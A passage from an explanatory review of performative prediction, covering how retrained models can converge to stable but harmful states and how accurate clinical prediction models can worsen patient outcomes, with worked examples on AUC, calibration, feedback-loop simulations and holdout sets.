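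PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)θ²

With β = γ = 1, ε = 0.75, and θ between −1 and 1, the performative risk is −0.25θ², which is lowest at the two ends and highest at zero. Retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 each round. A bank that started with θ = 1, one of the two best models, would move to 0.75, then 0.56, and eventually to zero, the worst. Each new model would look better than the one it replaced when measured on the latest data. The theorem's condition holds, since 0.75 is below 1, and its bound on the distance is 1.5, more than the distance from zero to either end.

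This happens in their example whenever ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β. Miller and colleagues built the loss to make the point, and it is not one that anybody would use to predict defaults. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, found a gap with ordinary squared error. In their setting, raising the prediction by one unit raises the average outcome by μ and its standard deviation by σ. The stable model's loss exceeds the optimal model's by a proportion of

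σ²/(1 − μ)²

If μ and σ are both 0.5, the stable model has twice the loss of the other. If the prediction affects only the average outcome and not the spread, σ is zero and the two models are the same. The gap therefore arises when a model can make outcomes more or less predictable, as the bank did by pushing default rates away from 50%.

Kabra and Patel also showed that retraining on a fixed number of new cases each round never fully settles, because every refit responds to chance variation in its sample. The size of this problem depends on the feedback, though they treat it as a serious failure. The long-run squared error is only a third larger than the sampling error of a single fit when μ = 0.5, but more than five times as large when μ = 0.9. Adding a penalty that keeps each new model close to the last one, and strengthening it over time, removes the problem.

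Finding the optimal model requires knowing how people would respond to models the bank has not tried. Miller and colleagues propose first estimating the distribution map, by deploying varied models and recording the results, and then choosing the model with the lowest predicted performative risk. In medicine, this would mean experimenting on patients with models that nobody expects to be the best.

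### Prediction error and welfare

Even an optimal model is optimal only at prediction. The loss function contains nothing about whether the people concerned live, graduate or repay.

Kehrenberg and colleagues use the example of American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. Suppose a model gives a student a 20% chance of graduating, which is correct if the school does nothing. The mean squared error for students like this is 0.16. If the school's help raises their actual chance to 80%, the error rises to 0.52. The prediction is much less accurate because the help worked, so minimizing performative risk would penalize the model for the school's success.

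Squared error is also symmetrical, so a group in which 95% of patients die is exactly as easy to predict as one in which 5% die. For the invented hospital, the optimal prediction is 8%, which overstates asthmatic patients' risk in intensive care but keeps them there. This prediction is good for patients only because a 5% death rate happens to be more predictable than a 20% one. If 99% of asthmatic patients died at home, the prediction with the lowest error would be 99%, provided the hospital sent patients home when their forecast was that hopeless.

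An organisation can include patient welfare in the loss, for instance by adding a penalty for each death. It would then be choosing a treatment policy, and would need to know what happens to patients under each treatment.

### Strong feedback and a steady signal

The convergence theorem applies when a model has little influence on its data. On a video platform that influence may be large, because people mostly watch what the platform shows them. Hardt (2026) proved in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that retraining can still find something useful there, as long as part of the outcome does not depend on the model.

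Suppose a model predicts how long people will watch each video, measured relative to the average. After the platform deploys predictions f, the expected watch time of video x is

αf\*(x) + βf(x)

Here f\* is the quality of the video, which Hardt calls the stable signal, and α is its strength. The feedback, β, is the extra watch time that comes from a higher prediction, and has nothing to do with the smoothness constant of the earlier theorem. Hardt adds a penalty, δ, on large predictions. For each video, the next model chooses the prediction a that minimises

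(a − expected watch time)² + δa²

Setting the derivative to zero gives a = expected watch time/(1 + δ). The new model is therefore

f(t+1) = [αf\* + βf(t)]/(1 + δ)

With α = 0.2, β = 1.5 and δ = 1, the feedback is more than seven times as strong as the signal, and each refit equals 0.1f\* + 0.75f(t). Each round shrinks the first model's contribution by a quarter and adds a little of the true signal. The predictions converge to 0.2/(2 − 1.5) = 0.4 times quality. Even a model that starts with the ranking exactly backwards, at −1 times quality, has the right order after the fifth refit.

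Without the penalty, each refit is 0.2f\* + 1.5f(t), so the backwards model would go from −1 to −1.3 to −1.75 times quality. An unpenalised stable model exists at −0.4 times quality, but retraining moves away from it because any distance from it grows by half every round. That stable model ranks the worst videos first, yet it is perfectly accurate, because the platform hides the good videos and people watch them less, as the model predicted.

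The penalised model ranks the videos correctly but underestimates watch time, predicting 0.4 times quality when the actual figure is 0.8 times quality. Hardt says explicitly that retraining recovers the direction of the signal but not its size. A correct ranking is enough for choosing which video to show first, but a hospital that treats everyone above a 10% risk would also need the predicted risks to be accurate.

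Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a stronger penalty can make retraining converge by eliminating the meaningful stable models. But in this example, the penalty eliminates a stable model that a platform would be better off without.

If the formula is right, the platform can find the signal without waiting for retraining to converge. The backwards model's first two refits are −0.65 and −0.3875 times quality, so its predictions change by 0.35 and then 0.2625 times quality. The ratio of the second change to the first is 0.75, and multiplying it by 1 + δ gives the feedback, 1.5. The platform can then subtract the feedback from the results to get the signal.

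The ranking is guaranteed to stay correct only if feedback is equally strong for every video. Hardt also gives the formula for uneven feedback, in which each prediction converges to its own signal divided by (1 + δ − β). Suppose one video has a signal of 0.2 and feedback of β = 1.5, and a better one has a signal of 0.3 and feedback of β = 0.5. With δ = 1, the prediction for the first settles at 0.4 and the prediction for the second at 0.2, so the worse video ranks higher. This could easily happen on a platform where some kinds of video benefit more than others from promotion.

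### Stability from low regret

For cases with no stable model, Farina and Perdomo allow an organisation to choose at random among several models. They call such a mixture stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces.

They show that a mixture like this always exists and is easy to find, however people respond. Their method uses regret, a standard measure for algorithms that learn one case at a time. Regret is the total loss of the models the algorithm used, minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight on the same data. Many common algorithms, including versions of gradient descent, guarantee that average regret falls towards zero. If an organisation runs one of them for T rounds and then picks at random among the T resulting models, the mixture is stable to within the average regret.

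The proof is short because these algorithms have an unusually strong guarantee, which holds even if an opponent sees each model before choosing the data that will test it. A population that reacts to a model can do nothing worse than that. The remaining step is to replace the loss on the observed cases with the expected loss, and the differences between the two average out to zero.

The invented hospital can get a stable mixture by refitting the model on all its past records, weighting every year equally, instead of on last year's alone. Suppose it starts with one year from the doctors' time, when 5% of asthmatic patients died. In year 1 the model predicts 5%, so the hospital sends asthmatic patients home, and 20% die. The average death rate in the records rises to 12.5%, so these patients go to intensive care for the next four years, until the average falls to 7.5%. In year 6 they go home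 again. The pattern repeats every five years, and the predictions settle around 8%, which is also the average death rate over each cycle.

No fixed prediction would fit the pooled records better than 8%, so the mixture is stable. But the doctors had kept the death rate at 5%, so three more asthmatic patients in every hundred now die. The guarantee compares models only on the data that the mixture produced, so it does not cover what would have happened if the hospital had deployed another model or kept its doctors. Farina and Perdomo note that stable solutions can have the highest performative risk, and they leave open when stability and optimality coincide.

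If the hospital picks at random among the models separately for each patient, about one asthmatic patient in five goes home. The advantage for whoever trains the next model is that this restores the overlap that a fixed threshold destroys, but the hospital then treats identical patients differently.

Their method can require many deployments, which is a problem because a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of cases a day but release only a few dozen models a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reduces the deployments needed to roughly the number of parameters times the logarithm of the desired precision. Making the result ten times more precise then adds a fixed number of deployments instead of multiplying them. The paper also shows that when εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in its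 mixture gives a single stable model.

### If human judgement was the signal

Hardt's result requires α to be above zero. None of these proofs directly addresses what happens when an organisation removes the people who supplied the model-independent signal, so the answer here is an inference from Hardt's formula.

Whether retraining data still carry an outside signal depends largely on what the model predicts. Deaths and defaults still happen when a model makes the decisions, so illness and income continue to supply a signal. Removing the doctors may change that signal, as it did for the asthmatic patients, but new records will reflect the change. But if a model learns from teachers' essay grades and then does all the grading, the next model's training data contain only the last model's grades. This makes α zero, because the signal came from the teachers.

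With α = 0, β = 1.5 and δ = 1, each refit is 0.75 times the previous model. The scores shrink, but the order of the essays never changes. If the last model trained on teachers' grades underrated an unusual style of writing, every later model would underrate it too. When the new grades are exact copies of the old model's and there is no penalty, retraining leaves any model unchanged. Every model is then stable, however badly it grades, so the school could learn nothing about the quality of its grading from a successful stability check.

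Chance errors would make the problem worse, because they accumulate without a teacher's fresh grades to correct the model after an unlucky sample. If the errors are independent and equally large, the typical total error after 100 rounds would be about ten times that of one round.

The same arithmetic suggests that keeping a few teachers would help a lot. If they grade a random 10% of essays each round and the model grades the rest, the gap between the model and the teachers' standard shrinks by 10% a round, and 22 rounds close about nine tenths of it. Hardt proves an equivalent result for language models trained partly on their own text. The teachers have to grade without seeing the model's score, because if they defer to it, the model is trained on its own scores again.

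Hardt also assumes that every kind of case keeps appearing in the data with its outcome. A lender that rejects everyone below a certain score violates this assumption, and no amount of retraining on the borrowers it accepts will correct its mistakes about the people it rejects.

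## Proofs that an accurate model can do harm

The convergence theorem does not cover the step from the historical policy to the first model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues analysed that step in their 2025 paper and proved that a model can make patients' outcomes worse while its discrimination, measured on new patients, stays the same or improves.

### The setting

They kept the setting simple. Patients differ in one recorded feature, x, which has two values, such as a slow-growing or a fast-growing tumour. The historical policy ignores this feature, so doctors treat either everyone or no one. The model, f, predicts the probability of an outcome from the feature, and the hospital then treats only patients whose prediction is above a threshold, λ:

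πf(x) = 1 if f(x) > λ, otherwise 0

The threshold lies between the model's two predictions, so one group gets the treatment and the other doesn't. Doctors used to treat both groups alike, so treatment changes for exactly one of them.

The rule treats the patients at highest risk if the predicted outcome is bad, such as a heart attack, and those with the best prospects if it is good, such as surviving for a year. Hospitals may prefer to treat patients with the best prospects when a treatment is scarce or hard on the patient. In small cell lung cancer, for example, prognostic scores such as the Manchester score help doctors avoid giving aggressive treatment to patients who they expect would not benefit.

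The proofs depend on two definitions:

- A model is harmful to a group if the group's outcomes are worse under πf than under π0.
- A model and its threshold are self-fulfilling if AUC(πf) ≥ AUC(π0), meaning that the model's AUC is at least as high after deployment as before.

In this setting, harm to one group also makes the average outcome worse, because the other group's outcomes stay the same.

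Van Amsterdam's definition of "self-fulfilling" is narrower than the usual one. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2026) use the term for predictions that lead to decisions that confirm them, as when a forecast of death leads doctors to withdraw life-saving care. Van Amsterdam's definition uses AUC, which depends only on how a model ranks patients, so a model can meet the definition even if its predicted probabilities turn out to be wrong.

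### The radiotherapy example

In the paper's main example, a cancer centre wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life, because the treatment has side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the longest predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws it from the patients who were benefiting from it.

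The example has no survival rates, so suppose 100 patients have slow tumours and 100 have fast ones. Of those with slow tumours, 70% survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast tumours, 50% survive six months with radiotherapy and 30% without it.

| | Slow tumours | Fast tumours | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's predicted survival | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Survivors when everyone gets radiotherapy | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 120 of 200 |
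| Survivors when only slow tumours get it | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 100 of 200 |

When a model makes only two different predictions, its AUC is the average of two proportions, as van Amsterdam and colleagues show in their appendix. Here these are the share of survivors who had slow tumours and the share of those who died who had fast tumours:

Before: (70/120 + 50/80) / 2 = (0.583 + 0.625) / 2 = 0.604

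After: (70/100 + 70/100) / 2 = 0.70

Survival falls from 60% to 50%, and AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70. The patients who lost the treatment were already more likely to die, so their extra deaths make the two groups easier to tell apart. A centre that monitored only AUC would think the model was working better than expected.

Nobody could have worked out the 30% from the centre's records, because they contained no untreated patients. If the centre had known this figure, it could have given radiotherapy only to patients with fast tumours, halving the number of treatments without any extra deaths.

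### When harm and a rising AUC coincide

If the treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in both groups, the model is always self-fulfilling. Either the group with the higher prediction gains the treatment and its outcome rate rises, or the group with the lower prediction loses the treatment and its outcome rate falls. Either change widens the gap that AUC measures. If the treatment makes the outcome less likely in both groups, the gap narrows and AUC falls.

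The model does harm if it leads the hospital to take the treatment away from patients who benefited from it or give it to patients it hurts. This can easily happen without a fall in AUC. For example, if a hospital used to give everyone a helpful treatment and now reserves it for the patients with the best prospects, the change will always do harm and AUC will never fall.

A model can do harm even when the treatment helps all patients equally. Suppose radiotherapy raised survival from 60% to 70% for patients with slow tumours and from 40% to 50% for those with fast ones. Withdrawing it from the fast group would lower overall survival from 60% to 55% and raise AUC from 0.60 to 0.65.

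Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist at the University of Edinburgh, gave another hypothetical case in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms*. A hospital builds a model that predicts recovery after knee replacement, to find patients who need intensive rehabilitation. Because places are limited, the hospital instead gives them to the patients with the best predicted recovery. The others get less physiotherapy and recover badly, which makes the model's predictions appear correct.

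When the predicted outcome is bad and the hospital treats high-risk patients, a harmful model is self-fulfilling only if the treatment hurts the people who receive it. This is less likely, because regulators usually require evidence that a treatment helps on average, but such a treatment can still hurt a particular group.

None of these conditions involves the model's accuracy on the old data, so a model with an AUC of 0.9 before deployment is no safer in this respect than one with an AUC of 0.6.

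### The eight cases

Three facts determine whether a deployment in this setting helped or hurt: whether the predicted outcome is good or bad, whether doctors used to treat everyone or no one, and whether AUC rose or fell. Van Amsterdam and colleagues set out all eight combinations.

| Predicted outcome | Historical policy | Group whose treatment changes | AUC after deployment | Effect of deployment |
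|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Treat everyone | Poor prospects, loses treatment | Rises | Harmful |
| Good | Treat everyone | Poor prospects, loses treatment | Falls | Beneficial |
| Good | Treat no one | Good prospects, gains treatment | Rises | Beneficial |
| Good | Treat no one | Good prospects, gains treatment | Falls | Harmful |
| Bad | Treat everyone | Low risk, loses treatment | Rises | Beneficial |
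| Bad | Treat everyone | Low risk, loses treatment | Falls | Harmful |
| Bad | Treat no one | High risk, gains treatment | Rises | Harmful |
| Bad | Treat no one | High risk, gains treatment | Falls | Beneficial |

Half the cases in which AUC rises are harmful, as are half the cases in which it falls. The invented pneumonia hospital, whose AUC fell from 0.53 to 0.45, belongs in the sixth row if hospital care counts as the treatment. An AUC check would have flagged a problem there, but not at the cancer centre.

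The last row probably shows the most common way for a good model to look bad. Suppose a second cancer centre has the same kinds of patients but has never offered radiotherapy. Without it, 70% of patients with fast tumours and 30% of those with slow ones die within six months, and a model that predicts death has an AUC of 0.70. The centre starts treating the high-risk group, whose death rate falls to 50%. Deaths among 200 patients fall from 100 to 80, and AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60. If the managers withdrew the model because its AUC had fallen, 20 more patients would die.

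Balcarcel and colleagues describe the same problem with a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the blood pressure holds, and the warnings look like false alarms. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest this as one possible explanation for poor results such as those of the Epic sepsis score, a widely used hospital warning system. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) report a similar effect in AI training in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*. A checking model's AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.51 because the system being checked had stopped making most of the errors that the checking model was meant to detect.

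### How large the changes in AUC can be

To see whether these cases require extreme assumptions, van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated AUC and average outcomes before and after deployment for 4,632 combinations of assumed values. The feature was present in 20% or 50% of patients and multiplied the odds of the outcome by 1.1 to 2.5. The treatment multiplied the odds by 1/2.5 to 2.5, and its effect could differ between the groups by a factor in the same range.

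Every combination agreed with the table. The researchers then kept only the combinations in which the treatment helped on average, since doctors would be unlikely to use it otherwise. Harmful self-fulfilling models remained, and some gained more than 0.1 in AUC. These models occurred without extreme treatment effects or large differences in effect between the groups. Radiotherapy in the worked example multiplies the fast group's odds of survival by 2.3, which is within the range the researchers tested.

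The calculation used no patient data, so it does not show how often hospitals deploy such models. But it makes the problem hard to dismiss as a mathematical curiosity.

### What calibration reveals

A calibration check would catch the harm at the first cancer centre, because the model predicts that 50% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive and only 30% do.

This holds generally in the paper's setting. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on the historical data, so that its prediction for each group equals the group's old outcome rate. If it is also calibrated after deployment, its prediction also equals the new rate, so the two rates are the same. By the formula from the discussion of Lucas, the rates match only if the group's treatment did not change or has no effect on the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment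 is not useful for treatment decisions.

That conclusion is too strong if a treatment has drawbacks that the predicted outcome doesn't include. Suppose the first centre had used predictions of death instead, and kept radiotherapy only for high-risk patients. Patients with slow tumours would have lost a treatment that did not help them. Survival would have stayed at 70% and 50%, so the model would have remained perfectly calibrated, but 100 patients would have avoided the side effects, which was the centre's original aim. The theorem shows only that such a model changed no decision that mattered for survival, so the model could still have been useful in other ways.

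A model can be poorly calibrated after deployment without having done harm. At the second centre, the model predicts that 70% of patients with fast tumours will die, and 50% do. The prediction is off by 20 points, as at the first centre, but here it is off because 20 lives were saved.

Fewer patients survived than predicted at one centre and more at the other, so the direction of the error distinguishes the two. A summary score that squares the errors would lose that information. The direction is reliable evidence of the model's effect only if the model was well calibrated initially and nothing else has changed. If the first centre began to receive sicker patients, survival would fall short of the predictions regardless of the model's effect. A new drug could also hide the harm by bringing survival in the fast group back up to 50%.

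### Relaxing the assumptions

Real models use many features, and most doctors treat only some of their patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues left both complications to future work, but simple examples show that they matter.

With three groups, the table can be wrong. Suppose the first centre has 50 patients with slow tumours, 100 with fast ones, and 100 with a third kind. In the third group, 40% survive with or without radiotherapy. The centre used to give everyone radiotherapy and now gives it only to patients with slow tumours. Overall survival falls from 50% to 42%. AUC also falls, from 0.61 to 0.58, because patients with fast tumours now do worse than the third group, which the model ranks below them. Under the second row of the table, this deployment would count as beneficial.

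The calibration theorem also applies only if each group has a different prediction. Suppose two equally large groups both have a predicted survival of 50%, and losing the treatment lowers survival to 30% in one and raises it to 70% in the other. The average is still 50%, so the model looks calibrated. If the mix of patients stays the same, calibration before and after the treatment change guarantees only that average survival is unchanged. Checking calibration separately in each group would reveal the changes.

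If the historical policy was not constant, the same change in AUC can accompany either harm or benefit. Suppose doctors at two hospitals used to treat a random half of their patients, and at both they now treat only the half with good prospects.

| | Survival, good prospects (untreated / treated) | Survival, poor prospects (untreated / treated) | Overall survival, before and after | AUC, before and after |
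|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 60% / 70% | 30% / 50% | 52.5% → 50% | 0.625 → 0.70 |
| Hospital B | 50% / 70% | 30% / 40% | 47.5% → 50% | 0.625 → 0.70 |

The hospitals' AUCs are identical throughout, but one deployment increased deaths and the other reduced them. Unlike the cancer centre, these hospitals had overlap because their historical policy was mixed, so they could have estimated the effects of treatment from their own records before deploying anything.

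Retraining removes the miscalibration that would have revealed the harm. If the first cancer centre refits its model on the first year's data, the new model predicts 30% survival for fast tumours. The centre still withholds radiotherapy from those patients and 30% of them survive, so the new model is perfectly calibrated, with an AUC of 0.70, and performatively stable. The centre can detect the harm only by comparing current survival with survival under the old practice or with the original model's predictions.

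Good calibration after retraining is therefore weak evidence of benefit. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) showed that calibration is always achievable, no matter how predictions influence outcomes. Like Farina and Perdomo's stable mixtures, calibrated predictions may have to be partly random and can have the highest performative risk, even if they are accurate within many subgroups at once.

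### What to measure instead

Van Amsterdam and colleagues want developers and hospitals to focus on changes in treatment and patient outcomes. They noted in 2025 that American and European drug regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI centred on predictive performance. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is better than tracking predictive performance, but other policies may change at the same time. They prefer cluster-randomised trials, which give the model to some caregivers and not to others, with smaller clinical studies as a fallback. They offer their own table for judging, after the fact, whether a model that nobody tested properly did harm, and do not recommend it for new models.

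In *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) argue that conventional randomised trials are poorly suited to clinical AI because they take a long time and assume a fixed product, while the models keep changing. This objection is reasonable for a model that a hospital refits every few months, but it doesn't make AUC a better substitute for a trial.

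Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend that developers build models that predict outcomes under each treatment option. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, 2025) makes the same recommendation and adds that developers should state the treatment conditions under which a prediction holds.

Accuracy monitoring can also take treatment into account. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, consider a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. If doctors arrange follow-up appointments for the patients it flags, fewer of them return, and the flags look less accurate. Feng and colleagues propose tracking how often the predictions are right with follow-up and, separately, without it. Hospitals can estimate this by assigning some follow-ups at random. They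 can also use ordinary records if doctors still arrange follow-up for some patients and not for similar ones, which doesn't happen at a hospital that follows a strict risk threshold.

Ian Simpson, a professor of biomedical informatics at the University of Edinburgh, told the Science Media Centre that the problem is less acute for models that diagnose a condition the patient already has. A prediction of pneumonia from a chest X-ray can change the treatment but not whether the patient had pneumonia when the X-ray was taken. Simpson also said that outcome prediction models were not yet widely used in Britain's National Health Service.

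*Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to judge an updated model without a new trial. The method takes data from a trial of an earlier model, checks which of the new model's predictions would have been correct, and assumes that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one. This gives upper and lower limits on the new model's effect. In the paper's simulations of bail decisions without an earlier trial, the gap between these limits was more than three times as wide for a model that raised many alerts as for one that raised few. The method explicitly assumes that predictions do not influence the outcome they predict, so it can't be applied to the cancer centre's survival model.

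## Simulations of clinical retraining and of proposed corrections

The proofs about accurate but harmful models cover a single deployment of a model with one feature. Hospitals use models with dozens of features and retrain them, which is hard to analyse on paper, so several research groups have used simulations instead. They start with real patient records and make assumptions about how doctors will respond to a prediction and how that response will affect the patient's outcome. They then change the recorded outcomes to fit these assumptions, retrain the model on the altered records, and repeat.

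Researchers running a simulation still have the original outcomes, so they can measure how far the retrained model has moved from the truth. A hospital can't, because it sees only what happened after its doctors responded. A simulation can therefore show that a mechanism works and how large its effect is under the stated assumptions, but not how often hospitals meet those assumptions.

### False alarms that come true

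Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They used records of 31,269 stays of at least 48 hours at a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019, with 47 features for each stay. About 10% of the patients died.

The concern was false alarms, meaning wrong predictions of death. A doctor who believes such a prediction may give the patient palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient then dies. The prediction now looks correct in the records, and a model retrained on them will predict death for more patients like this one. Wrong predictions of survival have no such effect in the simulation, because the patient gets treatment and dies anyway.

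In each round, the model made predictions for a new batch of patients. For every false alarm, the simulation changed the recorded outcome from survival to death with a probability equal to the doctors' trust in the model. The researchers then updated the model and reset its threshold so that 20% of recorded survivors would get a false alarm.

When doctors always trusted the model, its false-alarm rate kept rising on separate test patients whose outcomes the simulation had not altered. Resetting the threshold could not hold the rate at 20%, because many false alarms appeared correct in the altered records. The updates made the model predict death for more patients but left the ranking of patients by risk roughly the same, so the AUC of a logistic regression stayed stable.

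Without this feedback, a model updated every year did much better than one trained on data from 1996 and 1997 and never updated, but with the feedback, the model that was never updated did better. Refitting on the past year's data alone was among the worst options, although earlier research had found it the best way to cope with a change in the hospital's record system. A method that handles ordinary drift well can therefore do badly when the model has affected its own data.

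These results rest on the extreme assumption that doctors act on every wrong prediction of death and that all of those patients die. Of 1,000 patients, about 900 would otherwise survive, and a 20% false-alarm rate means 180 of them would be wrongly predicted to die. If all 180 died, mortality would rise from 10% to 28% in the first round, which a hospital would surely notice. Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis. When they assumed that doctors followed only some of the predictions, the false-alarm rate rose much more slowly.

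In another simulation, doctors' trust in the model fell as false alarms increased, which helped with one type of model but not with another. Even where it helped, the simulated doctors had an unrealistic advantage, because their trust depended on the false-alarm rate in the original, unaltered data. Real doctors would see a patient die after each false alarm they acted on, so they would probably trust the model more.

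The researchers suggest detecting the feedback by watching for an unexplained rise in sensitivity, the share of actual deaths that the model predicted. For a model trained on 1,000 patients with a 20% false-alarm rate, this test detected the feedback after 20 new patients, and the false-alarm rate had not risen. For a model trained on 100 patients, it took 30 new patients, and the false-alarm rate had reached 46% by then.

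### Choices that make the feedback worse

In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) looked at what engineers could do about the problem. They mostly assumed full automation, in which every false alarm is recorded as a real case, and added datasets on income and credit risk to the hospital data.

The choice of threshold mattered a great deal. The threshold that initially scored best on a standard accuracy measure gave a 19% false-alarm rate on the hospital data. A stricter threshold, with a 9% rate, scored slightly worse at first but led to a better model over the following years. Simple models also lasted better. A neural network with four hidden layers eventually beat logistic regression without feedback, but with feedback and a 20% false-alarm rate it deteriorated much faster, because it was flexible enough to fit the wrong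 labels. Standard methods for limiting that flexibility helped substantially.

Updating more often did little harm if the engineers kept all the old data, but much more if they discarded old data as new data arrived, because the false labels then made up a growing share of the remaining data.

The researchers also compared a fully automated model with one that doctors could overrule. The automated model had a 10% false-alarm rate. The other had a 20% rate, but the researchers assumed that half its false alarms, chosen at random, did no damage, for example because doctors overruled them. Both models produced about the same number of false labels at first, but the one with corrections deteriorated considerably less. Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms removes only the borderline errors and leaves those involving patients with high scores, while random corrections remove some of both.

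Adam and colleagues tried several statistical methods for finding the false labels already in the records, but on the credit data none did better than chance. Discarding the record of every new patient whom the model had predicted would die was crude, but it worked best on the hospital data. A hospital could also record a doctor's opinion before showing the doctor the prediction, but the researchers thought this feasible only for a random fraction of patients.

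Many hospitals first test a model in a "silent trial", running it on current patients without showing doctors the results. Such a trial cannot detect this problem, because the predictions cannot change patients' outcomes if doctors don't see them.

### Successful models and their replacements

Correct alarms can also corrupt the data, because doctors may act on them and save the patient. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) analyses what happens when a hospital then replaces the score that raised the alarm.

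Suppose a score correctly estimates that certain patients have a 40% risk of a heart attack, and doctors respond with a drug that lowers it to 10%. A new model trained on these patients' records will estimate their risk at 10%. If the hospital then replaces the old score with the new model, doctors will see a low risk and stop prescribing the drug, and 40% of these patients will have heart attacks. The new model was accurate only while doctors were acting on the old score, and its error after the switch is larger when the drug is more effective.

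Repeated updates can alternate between high and low estimates, as they did in the invented hospital, or settle on one. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) explains why settling may be no better. Suppose a patient's risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment, and doctors treat more intensively when the score is higher. The score might settle at 30%, which would be performatively stable because it leads to partial treatment and a true risk of 30%. But the patient would get milder treatment than a 50% risk calls for, even if full treatment cost almost nothing.

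Models can also interfere with each other. Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated this with 130,000 intensive-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. According to OR Manager's *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings* (2023), they examined retraining a model after use, building a new model after another has been in use, and using two models at the same time. They found that using a model can change the conditions it was trained under and make its predictions worse.

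For example, a hospital's warnings of kidney failure may lead doctors to treat some patients early. A model trained on those records to predict death will rate such patients as fairly low-risk, and will underestimate their risk if the hospital later turns the warnings off. If both models run together, each prompts treatments that change the outcomes the other predicts. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems record which patients a model's predictions have affected, so that people building later models can tell which outcomes may be misleading.

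### Measurements from a working system

The size of all these effects depends on how often an alert changes what happens to a patient. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) based that figure on observations of CHARTwatch, a model that has warned of deteriorating patients on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed patients' charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians had expected 36, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34.

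The researchers simulated retraining under a range of assumptions. In the version closest to what they had observed, an alert had a 10% chance of saving the patient. Each retraining lowered the AUC by less than 2%, although the losses added up.

This result is far milder than the worst-case results. George Adam, the lead author of those studies, is also an author of this one. The result comes from a single hospital where clinicians remained in charge and disagreed with a third of the alerts. A system that acted on every alert automatically would probably change more outcomes and so contaminate more of its data.

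Colacci and colleagues found that it may help to discard data from patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate, since the alert may have saved them. But this also discards the real false alarms, which the next model needs to learn from.

### Withholding the score from a random group

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose that hospitals protect their training data by randomly selecting a group of patients, called a holdout set, for whom nobody calculates a score. Doctors treat these patients without a score, and the next model is trained only on their records.

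The example is ASPRE, which uses scans early in pregnancy to estimate a woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers the risk but has slight risks of its own, so doctors do not give it to everyone. Women in the holdout set would get aspirin according to ordinary best practice. Women who had a score but took no aspirin could not replace the holdout set, because most of them would have low-risk scores.

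The holdout set has to be large enough to train a good model, but everyone in it goes without the benefit of the score. A simplified version of the calculation shows how to balance the two. Let N be the number of patients and n the number held out. Doing without the score costs each held-out patient k on average, and the new model's inaccuracy costs each of the others c/n, which shrinks as the training data grow. The total cost is

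kn + (N − n)c/n

which is lowest when n = √(cN/k). With k = 1 and c = 100, a hospital with 10,000 patients should hold out 1,000 of them, or 10%. A health system with a million patients should hold out 10,000, or 1%. Holdout sets are therefore much easier to justify for a national score than for one hospital's.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also allow for repeated updates and gradually changing risks. They prove that the cumulative loss then needs to grow only in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients, so a thousand times as many patients would mean about a hundred times the loss. If a score has a lasting error, the loss grows in proportion to N, because the error affects every patient.

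They make a similar ethical argument, that a holdout set limits the harm to the people in it, while the alternatives make the score inaccurate for the whole population. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) are less comfortable with holdout sets. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, they argue that once clinicians have built a tool into their routine, withholding its output may put patients at risk or unfairly reduce the care they get.

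A holdout set also cannot repair a model that was wrong from the start, because it recovers the risk under doctors' usual care rather than the risk without treatment. In the invented hospital, doctors would send every held-out asthmatic patient to intensive care, and the hospital, following the next model, would again send asthmatic patients home. The method suits scores used to add treatment to usual care, but not scores used to take treatment away. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that ASPRE may have a mild form of this flaw, because some women in its original data may have taken aspirin because their doctors were worried about them.

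The method also requires doctors who can still make the decision without a score. An organisation that has fully replaced them may have nobody left to treat the patients in the holdout set.

### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

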